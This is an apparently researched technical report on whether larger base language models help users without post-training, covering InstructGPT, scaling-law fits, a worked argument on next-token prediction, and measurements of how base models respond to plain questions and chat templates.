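# Whether a Larger Base Model Becomes Helpful Without Further Training

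## The assumption that a well-read model becomes helpful

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Companies turn base models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training them further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of the models' answers. One might expect a large enough base model to start helping people without this further training, because its training text holds far more explanation, advice and instruction than any person could read.

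OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives an example against this assumption. It announces InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, and compares the two models' responses to the same request: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. GPT-3 instead produced four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

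In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern, as though the request were text on a random webpage. A page containing that request could well be a list of exercises for a writing class, where the next item would be another exercise. The exact items matter little, and Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports a version from Leike with climate change in the list. However, OpenAI chose the sample to introduce a new product, and one sample cannot show how often GPT-3 did this or whether a larger model would have done the same.

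### The case for the assumption

In its strongest form the assumption runs as follows. A large body of text contains an enormous number of good answers, in textbooks, tutorials, question forums and transcripts of patient teachers. To predict that text well, a model has to pick up what separates a good answer from a bad one. A larger model predicts better, so it must have picked up more of this. With enough size, then, the model will know very well what it is to help someone, and when someone asks, it will help. ("Know" is shorthand here. It means that the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, carry the information in a form that affects what the model writes.)

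Everyday experience supports this assumption, because hardly anyone outside the field has typed a question into a base model. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service the day it was announced, and customers who wanted the original GPT-3 then had to ask for it. The chat products that followed have all had further training too. A user who sees each new, larger model answer better than the last can easily conclude that size is why the models answer questions at all.

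The assumption also draws on a comparison with people. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, pointed out that a person can usually do a new language task after a brief instruction, such as a request to say whether a sentence describes something happy or sad, or at most a couple of examples. Someone who knows about the moon landing and hears a child ask about it will normally explain it. But that person already takes the question as addressed to them, which is separate from knowing the answer. A text predictor receives only the words of the question, which also appear on worksheets, in novels and in unanswered forum posts.

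Researchers have argued for parts of the assumption. The earliest clear version comes from Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. They started from the observation that a system which can do many tasks has to model

p(output | input, task),

the probability of an output given both an input and the task to perform on it. Ordinary text can spell out all of these in a row: an instruction to translate into French, then an English sentence, then the French one. A conventional translation system trains only on producing the French part. A text predictor trains on the whole sequence, the French part included. The conventional objective is therefore the same objective evaluated on a subset of the text, and a model that predicted the whole as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. From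 this they speculated that a language model "with sufficient capacity" would begin to infer and perform the tasks that its training text demonstrates, because doing so improves its predictions.

Their results gave this considerable support. They trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web documents. When they gave the largest model a document followed by questions about it, its answers scored 55 on a reading-comprehension test that measures overlap with reference answers. This matched or beat three of four comparison systems, without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples. Across tasks, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

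This is good evidence that prediction teaches tasks and that size helps, but weaker evidence that prediction alone produces an assistant. Radford and colleagues called their setup slightly toy-like, and in preliminary experiments the models learned much more slowly than under explicit supervision. Their argument also starts from text in which the output follows the task. A document followed by questions and answers is such a text, so its most likely continuation is an answer. The moon-landing request had no such context, so GPT-3 also had to predict whether an explanation would come next.

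Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper and later OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to the assumption in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He was disputing the claim that a system which predicts human text can never do better than humans. He argued that if the base network is smart enough, one can just ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the network could extrapolate from its data about ordinary people, because predicting them well means understanding the thoughts and feelings behind what they do. The assumption relies on this same step from prediction to understanding. But Sutskever's question tells the network what kind of person to predict, and a user who just wants to hear about the moon landing does not include that description. He also did not suggest that a good base model would make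 other work on alignment unnecessary, and said in the same interview that he expected a combination of approaches.

Other writers apply the argument to values in general, including helpfulness. The essay *Alignment By Default* proposes that systems with strong predictive power will come to use "natural abstractions" internally, meaning summaries of whatever information is relevant far away, and asks whether human values are one of these abstractions. Harry Law's *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) argues that human writing is so full of judgments about what is reasonable, kind or useful that a language model which predicts it well absorbs them, and that later training mostly selects among tendencies already there. Law expects models to absorb these judgments more deeply as they grow, and credits this with part of the improvement from one generation of assistants to the next.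 But Law acknowledges that successive assistants differ in further training and data as well as size. Law also rejects the last step of the assumption: "Knowing what helpfulness looks like does not make it the default."

None of these authors claims that size alone yields an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who built InstructGPT, open *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by stating that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. They explain that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Their human judges also preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

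### From text predictor to assistant

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of next-token prediction on a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Many developers end it with mid-training on a smaller, selected set of data, which may include questions with answers and written instructions. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

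Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes how the model responds to people. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to requests. Some of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up others. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 such requests to produce responses like the contractors'. The training task at this stage is usually still next-token prediction, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains, but every request in the training text is now followed by a suitable response.

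Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then had the language model respond to about 31,000 more requests and adjusted it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. RLHF can therefore improve types of answer that nobody has written an ideal version of, as long as people can tell which of two attempts is better. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems.

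An assistant also needs a chat template, the fixed markers that show a model where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The assistant is still continuing a text, and its reply is whatever it writes after the marker that opens its turn. Raschka notes that a post-trained model can perform much worse when the template is wrong or missing, and that a base model isn't guaranteed to interpret the markers correctly. Chat products add the markers without showing them to users, so even a bare question reaches the model in a format that calls for an answer.

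The training stages differ greatly in size. Olmo 3 is a useful case because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, mid-training and a short stage on long documents, followed by post-training, which consists of instruction tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. For the version with 7 billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for mid-training and long documents together, and 45 billion for post-training, which is about 0.7% of the total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the corresponding figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion, so post-training accounts for about 0.3%.

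The share varies more when measured in computing time, and it has been growing. OpenAI said InstructGPT's additional training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and took this as a reason to think that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, about 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the GPU hours used for the base model, and predicts that the trend will continue. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days to train through the end of the base-model stages. Post-training took about 9 days, partly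 because the team ran each stage of it several times with different settings.

OpenAI's inference from the small share was reasonable for InstructGPT but is less reliable for a model trained with weeks of reinforcement learning. But much of that newer training is for reasoning and coding, so the total is a poor measure of how much training a model needs to answer a plain request.

### What counts as help

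Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define a helpful system as one that makes "a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question posed", without wasting words or effort, unless that would do harm. They add that it should ask for details when it needs them, respond with appropriate sensitivity and discretion, and ideally redirect a misguided request. Their example is a person who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level way of programming, and would do better with another approach.

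The important word is "attempt", because Askell and colleagues treat accuracy under honesty, a separate criterion. A model that tries to explain the moon landing and gets the year wrong has failed at honesty rather than helpfulness. InstructGPT's explanation for a six-year-old left out the rocket and the astronauts' names, but it was plainly an attempt. GPT-3 instead produced four requests that were fluent and sensible but didn't attempt the explanation. A stricter standard, such as whether the user's problem gets solved, would make it hard to tell a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it and writes something else.

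The assumption combines three questions that need different evidence. One is whether a base model can help, meaning that some prompt would lead it to do the task. A single success is enough to show this, but a failure is weak evidence against it because a better prompt might have worked. OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2022 post that carefully engineered prompts could get GPT-3 to perform tasks, so the moon-landing sample was not evidence that GPT-3 could not explain the moon landing.

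Whether a base model helps by default is a narrower question about how it responds to a plain request, without examples or special framing. The answer is how often it helps, because the model samples its continuation from the probabilities it assigns. Given the same request, it may explain the moon landing on one run and list more exercises on the next.

A larger model could easily write better explanations and more convincing worksheets while still producing the two in the same proportion. Testing whether size changes quality, proportion, or both requires comparing models that differ in size and little else, as Radford and colleagues did with their four. Comparing GPT-3 with a base model from 2026 would not isolate the effect of size, because the newer model is likely to have seen a good deal of text written by or for assistants.

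## What next-token prediction rewards

If pretraining succeeded completely, it would produce a perfect predictor of text. The training task has an exact definition, so before comparing real models of different sizes, we can calculate how often this predictor would answer a plain question.

### The loss and its two parts

Let q be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for that token is −ln q, where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was certain of the right token pays nothing, one that gave it an even chance pays 0.69, and one that gave it a chance of one in a hundred pays 4.61. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over the corpus:

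L = average of −ln q(next token | preceding tokens).

Pretraining adjusts the parameters only to lower this number. It treats a patient forum answer and a rude reply to the same question alike, as tokens to predict.

Now let p stand for the true frequencies, meaning how often each token really follows a given stretch of text in the kind of writing that makes up the corpus. Since −ln q equals −ln p + ln(p/q), the average splits in two:

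L = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the penalty that remains when a predictor uses the true frequencies. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty from using the model's probabilities instead. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the same split in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, and note that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The entropy depends only on the text, so pretraining can lower the penalty only by reducing the divergence.

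The entropy is above zero because a stretch of text rarely determines what comes next. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes the remaining uncertainty to "latent context", information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. In the moon-landing request, the missing information is the kind of page the text came from, and its absence limits how well anyone could predict the continuation. Majumdar proves that this limit holds for models of any size or design, because processing an input cannot add information about the output that the input lacked.

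Uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this in a collection of short children's-style stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in both it fell roughly as a power of the length. A bare question is a very short text, so it leaves a lot of uncertainty about what comes next.

### How the loss falls with size

The standard formula for the effect of size comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

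L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the amount by which even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of that ideal. B/D^β is the further shortfall from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Their published fit was

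L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

These constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366.

They found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent of D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The new constants are still rough, with a standard error of 1,293 on the 2085.4. But the corrected formula agrees with the rest of the original work. It puts the best use of a fixed computing budget at about 20 training tokens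 per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own model, Chinchilla, whereas the first fit implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the fit or to the ratio of 20.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats per token, made up of 1.82 for the entropy of the text, 0.08 for the model's limited size and 0.08 for limited data (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). More than nine-tenths of the predicted loss is therefore uncertainty in the text, which no larger model could remove. A model ten times larger, trained on the same data, would cut the size term to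 0.04.

Growth lowers the loss only slightly, but a great deal of what a model can do may depend on the last few hundredths of a nat. Chinchilla's predecessor Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the same formula gives it a loss of 2.00, just 0.03 higher. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they trained image-prediction models further to classify pictures. The larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the prediction loss had nearly levelled off.

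As N and D grow without limit, the two shrinking terms vanish and the loss approaches E. If E is the entropy of the text, the divergence falls to zero and the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. The model is then an exact imitator of the corpus, which means that it writes new text in which each kind of continuation appears as often as it does in writing of that sort. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that replayed random training documents would fail at the basic goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution the documents came from.

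This conclusion goes beyond what anyone has measured. Henighan and colleagues, who proposed reading the constant term as entropy and the shrinking term as divergence, state that this reading assumes an infinitely large transformer (the type of network used in almost all language models) could match the data exactly. The entropy is also an extrapolation. The two estimates of E above differ by more than the whole size term for Chinchilla, and when Schaeffer and colleagues raised or lowered every model's parameter count by a fixed number, the fitted E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. Majumdar derives a version in which only the scarcer of size and data limits the loss, and the formula above is a special case where the two are in balance. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, write that at very large sizes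 the loss falls more slowly than the law predicts. They conclude from tests on 32 models that only one component of the loss shrinks reliably with size.

Imitation also improves unevenly. Perfect predictors of the same corpus would all make the same predictions, so Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models of the same size that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Late in training the larger models grew more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words the models ended further apart than they began, even though their loss on those words fell during almost all of training. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times that size.

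These doubts are about how closely and how quickly a real model comes to match the corpus, which remains the target. If the loss of very large models stalls above the entropy, those models will imitate the corpus imperfectly, but nothing in the formula suggests that their remaining errors would make them more likely to answer people's questions.

### What a perfect imitator does with a question

An example with invented numbers shows how an exact imitator would treat a plain request. Suppose that a question with nothing before it can open four kinds of document, and that a helpful answer follows it more often in some kinds than in others.

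| Kind of document | Share of documents that open this way | How often a helpful answer follows | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forum thread | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Question-and-answer page | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Article | 10% | 30% | 3% |

Each contribution is the share multiplied by the frequency, and the contributions add up to 25%. A perfect predictor that samples from its probabilities will therefore answer this question one time in four. Otherwise it will add more questions to a list, write a forum reply that misses the point, or continue an article that opened with the question. The model can help, but by default it usually doesn't, and making it larger would not change this because its predictions are already perfect.

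Now take a model that gives a probability of 99% to answering. People would much prefer it. To compare the two, count only the penalty for the choice between answering and not answering, and leave out the penalty for the exact wording. The helpful model pays −ln 0.99, or 0.01, on the quarter of documents where an answer follows. On the other three quarters it pays −ln 0.01, or 4.61. Its average is

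0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 4.61 ≈ 3.46 nats.

The perfect predictor has a loss of −ln 0.25 or −ln 0.75 in the same proportions, which averages 0.56 nats, the entropy of the choice. The other 2.89 nats of the helpful model's loss are its divergence from the corpus. Each step of further pretraining would tend to make the helpful model less helpful.

A short calculation by Kalai and colleagues shows why, although they use it to explain factual errors. They multiply the model's probabilities for some set of continuations by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. As s moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the model's probability for the set minus the set's true frequency. If the two differ, some small adjustment of s will lower the loss, so training has not finished. They apply this to the set of outputs to which the model assigns fairly high probability, but the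 calculation works for any set, including the set of helpful answers. For the helpful model, the rate is 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74, and lowering the probability of an answer lowers the loss until the rate reaches zero at 25%. The model has to be flexible enough to make the adjustment, which here means it must be able to distinguish helpful continuations from others.

Some evidence suggests that real base models come close to this kind of match. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in which the pretrained model's probabilities agreed well with how often its answers were right. The agreement was worse after reinforcement learning. But the test measured confidence in the answers, and every question was set up so that an answer had to follow. It therefore only indirectly supports the claim that base models match the rate at which questions get answered at all.

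A larger model could also become more helpful in this example. A small model that underestimated the chance of an answer, at 10%, would have an average loss of 0.65 nats, and one that overestimated it, at 40%, would have a loss of 0.61. Making either model larger would move its estimate towards 25%, so the first would answer more often and the second less often. Someone who tested only the two smallest sizes of the first model might see helpfulness rise and expect it to keep rising. With this corpus, the rate of answering would stop rising at 25%, though the answers could keep improving until they were as good as those in the documents.

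### The effect of a cue

The 25% holds only for a question that arrives alone. Suppose the user writes "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. In the same invented corpus, this layout appears in 2% of question lists, 2% of forum threads, 60% of question-and-answer pages and 1% of articles. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each kind of document:

P(kind | cue) = P(kind) × P(cue | kind) ÷ P(cue).

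For question-and-answer pages, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The products for all four kinds of page sum to 0.135, which is P(cue).

| Kind of document | Share before the cue | Chance of the cue | Share after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | 50% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Forum thread | 20% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Question-and-answer page | 20% | 60% | 88.9% |
| Article | 10% | 1% | 0.7% |

If helpful answers are still as common within each kind, the chance of one is now about 81%. The cue is only a few characters long, but it has more than tripled the rate without changing any parameters. The model still imitates the corpus exactly, and the cue narrows down which part it imitates. In Majumdar's terms, the user has supplied some of the latent context. Practical ways of doing this fall under prompting.

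Theorists have used the same picture for language models in general. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes Xie and colleagues' model of pretraining, in which each document is generated from a hidden "concept" chosen at the start. To predict such documents well, a predictor must infer the concept from the text so far. Given enough examples of a task in its prompt, an ideal predictor identifies the right concept and performs the task.

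Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model can use words at a given distance only once it has seen enough data to detect the faint statistical link across that distance, so more training data lets it use text from further back. A better predictor should therefore pick up more of the signs that a text comes from a place where people answer questions. This is a good reason to expect larger models to respond more strongly to a suitable prompt, but not to expect more help when the prompt contains no such signs.

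How often the perfect predictor helps also depends on the text it learns to predict. If question-and-answer pages made up 80% of the documents that open with the question, and the other three kinds shrank in proportion, it would answer the bare question about 74% of the time. In instruction-tuning data, a suitable response follows every request, so an exact imitator of that data would nearly always answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) explain in *Position* that the loss in instruction tuning also counts only the tokens of the response. Next-token prediction therefore does not in itself prevent a model from being helpful.

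### How far the argument goes

A defender of the assumption can correctly reply that real corpora are full of examples of help, and that the loss rewards predicting them. On the question-and-answer pages above, an answer follows 90% of the time, so a model that gave answers a low probability there would incur a high loss. The loss also rewards whatever knowledge helps the model predict the answer's wording.

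Chan and colleagues seem to me too dismissive on this point.

They argue that a base model is trained for plausible text and that any correct reasoning it produces is "purely incidental" to that objective. They reject the objection that carefully chosen training data would fix this, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. They found examples in an open pretraining corpus from the Olmo project, including a passage that works through a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A base model that has learned from such pages might follow a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. This is a good reason not to treat every output of a base model as an attempt at the right answer. But where good answers reliably follow questions in the corpus, predicting those answers lowers the loss, so it is too strong to call correct reasoning "incidental"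 there.

Next-token prediction does reward modeling the writer's intentions, in line with Sutskever's argument, but the person who asks is often not the person who writes next. In the invented forum threads, the asker wants help every time and gets it 20% of the time. A perfect predictor could fully represent what the asker wants and still write an unhelpful reply four times out of five, because that is what the other people on the forum do.

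Sometimes the corpus even favours text that goes against the request. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. In one winning task, the prompt tells the model to repeat a sentence exactly, gives examples, and then supplies a sentence with a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake. Larger ones corrected it more often, probably because they had learned more firmly how such sentences normally go. People agreed with the intended answers to the winning tasks at least 98% of the time. Several of the trends reversed when researchers tested still larger models, and on another task performance improved at first and then got worse. The training objective alone therefore doesn't tell us whether a model of a given size will follow the request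 or produce the text more typical of the corpus.

The argument is weakest for prompts unlike anything in the corpus. The loss is an average over the corpus, so it doesn't constrain what a model does with text that never occurs there. Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple artificial language in which every sentence follows two rules: all the a's come before the b's, and there are equal numbers of each. They trained a transformer on these sentences, then gave it openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa". No correct sentence starts that way, so training had not rewarded any particular way of finishing one. Yet the model finished the string with equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs.

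They then trained two more versions with added examples of how to complete the broken openings. The examples were helpful for one version and misleading for the other. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on ordinary sentences, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal. So a model can acquire an ability that the loss never rewarded, and the loss doesn't show whether it has. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and the training method to produce some solutions rather than others. The logical point holds even though the language is far simpler than English. It applies directly to chat templates, because developers do not expect the templates' special markers to appear anywhere in the pretraining data, as Chan and colleagues note.

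Something similar holds for prompts that are merely rare. Suppose bare questions of the invented kind turn up once in every million tokens. A model that gave 99% probability to answering them would raise its average loss by about 2.9 millionths of a nat, while making Chinchilla ten times larger would lower its loss by about 45 thousandths. Two models could therefore have nearly the same loss but treat bare questions in opposite ways. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for learning from examples in a prompt. They show that for any allowed divergence, however small, some model within it lacks this ability when prompts are long enough. This weakens the claim that a very low loss guarantees imitation on every prompt. But training still pushes the model toward imitation, because each bare question incurs its full penalty, and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would contain about 1.4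 million of them.

The pretraining objective does not favour a helpful continuation over an equally common unhelpful one, and lowering the loss does not push a model to produce helpful continuations more often than they occur in its corpus. A base model may still help often, either because answers usually follow questions in its corpus or because training has left it with a tendency to help that the loss neither rewarded nor penalised. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments on real models.

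## What a base model does when given a question

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristic ways a base model responds to a plain question: it repeats the question, adds further questions, adds related context, or answers in a way people would not want. Once a base model has started to answer, it may also write the user's next message or fail to stop.

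### The usual continuations

Take the question "Why won't my bread dough rise?" The continuations quoted here are made up, but each is typical of its kind.

The model may repeat "Why won't my bread dough rise?" Many help pages list their questions at the top and repeat each one as a heading further down. The model may also add new questions, such as "Can I freeze the dough? Why is my crust so pale?" GPT-3 did this when given a prompt about the moon landing. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) also traces this behavior to web pages that list questions together.

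The model might add background, such as "I followed the recipe on the packet and left it overnight, but my kitchen is quite cold." It is writing as the person with the problem, as a forum post would continue. The text includes a likely cause but no advice on what to do.

Lin and colleagues' fourth pattern covers answers that are incoherent or not very informative. "Mine did that too, so I gave up and bought a loaf" is a natural forum reply, but it doesn't help the person asking. "Bad yeast" is also a poor answer, but it is an attempt to answer the question, so it counts as help under Askell and colleagues' definition.

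The model may give a better answer, such as "Your kitchen may be too cold. Try leaving the bowl somewhere warm for an hour." But it may then write the questioner's response, "Thanks, that worked! Does this work for pizza dough?", and reply to that as well, because pretraining rewards predicting the whole transcript, including both speakers.

A base model may also fail to stop after answering, for a similar reason. A model stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. In pretraining, that token usually marks the end of a document, and few documents end right after a useful answer. On a web page, the answer might be followed by a second opinion, an advertisement for flour and links to other recipes, so a base model may write those too. When testing base models from Meta's Llama family, Han labelled each request "Question:", and the program cut off the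 output if the model wrote that label again.

A base model can also undo its own answer by continuing the text. Chan and colleagues describe a base model choosing option C in a multiple-choice question and then generating a new question about whether the above answer is true or false. They note that this continuation would be coherent even if the prompt said to answer correctly, and exam papers often contain that instruction.

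Lin and colleagues' list doesn't include frequencies. Han's results give a rough idea of how a base model's responses compare with an assistant's. Han gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model 300 requests for things such as creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended answers, and sampled five responses to each. GPT-4 compared them with responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. When Han prompted the base model directly, without examples, it won only 11.4% of the comparisons. This win rate measures quality relative to a strong model, so a base model could attempt every request and still lose most comparisons.

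### Six base models and 500 mathematics problems

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly measured attempts to answer questions in six base models, to find which answered well enough to go straight into reinforcement learning without instruction tuning first. The models were Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters), the general-purpose Qwen2.5 (7 billion), DeepSeek-Math (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and DeepSeek-V3-Base (685 billion).

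Each model received 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics, in three formats. The first contained only the problem. The second was the template DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model made from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. It describes in ordinary English a user asking a question and an assistant thinking it through before answering, and it ends where the assistant's reasoning should begin. The third was the Qwen-Math template, which uses special chat markers and includes an instruction to reason step by step.

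GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then classified each response by whether it attempted to answer the question, "regardless of how complete or accurate the answer is". The answering rate is the percentage of responses classified as attempts. Attempting an answer is close to what this report means by helping by default, at least for mathematics problems.

Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted the fewest problems of the six models, which is why Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models attempted every problem. One of them was the smallest model in the test, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is more than 450 times its size.

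DeepSeek-V3-Base could do much more than this with the R1 template, which raised the answering rate of all the DeepSeek and Llama models. It then worked through problems in some detail. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it broke off a calculation with "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. With a suitable template and eight tries per problem, all six models produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to have something to reward.

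Liu and colleagues also tested the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five sets of mathematics problems and counted correct answers. The models always took the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding, and could write up to 3,000 tokens. The "four examples" column shows results from the traditional way of testing base models, which puts four solved problems before the new one.

| Model and test | No template | Four examples | Qwen-Math template | R1 template |
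|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 61.8 | 50.4 | 33.0 | 21.2 |
| Minerva Math | 15.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Average | 33.1 | 19.7 | 24.2 | 7.9 |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| AMC | 45.8 | 22.5 | 38.6 | 0.0 |
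| MATH-500 | 69.0 | 61.6 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 21.3 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 | 20.9 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 38.2 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 0.0 |

All figures are percentages. Liu and colleagues list the larger model's AIME 2024 score without a template as 0.2. This is evidently a misprint for 20.0, the only value that gives their average of 38.2.

Both models did best when given only the problem, with average scores 60 to 70% higher than with four worked examples. The R1 template, which made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often, lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 38.2% to zero. This drop shows that a template can hide an ability the model has, though it isn't clear from the scores whether the model stopped attempting the problems or got them wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included questions joined directly to their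 answers. If so, the model had learned to follow a bare question with an answer.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of model size. The models come from three developers, who trained them on different corpora and different amounts of text. Three of the six are specialised for mathematics, the only subject in the test. The parameter counts aren't directly comparable either, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. Only the two Qwen2.5-Math models differ mainly in size, and both answered every time, so comparing them cannot reveal whether size makes a model more likely to answer.

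A base model doesn't have to be large to answer by default, since one with 1.5 billion parameters did so on every problem. Being large doesn't guarantee it either, since DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. But the experiment can't show whether a smaller version of DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on the same text would have answered more or less often.

### What chat markers do to a base model

The R1 template is mostly plain English, and words like "User" and "Assistant" occur in ordinary transcripts, so it works as a cue, much like "Q:" and "A:" around a question. Lin and colleagues found that a simple template of headings had a similar effect. They attribute this to the clear boundaries, which help a base model start and end its response in the right places.

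Each special chat marker is a single token in the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers that the network reads in place of the token. If a marker never appears during pretraining, the model cannot learn what usually follows it. The marker that opens the assistant's turn may therefore give a base model almost no useful information, whereas a post-trained model has seen it before every response it was trained on.

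In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that prompts in chat format made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce "token-level gibberish". They removed the chat markers and began each prompt with an instruction to answer the question that followed. They conclude that the chat format is a product of post-training rather than a property of the underlying model.

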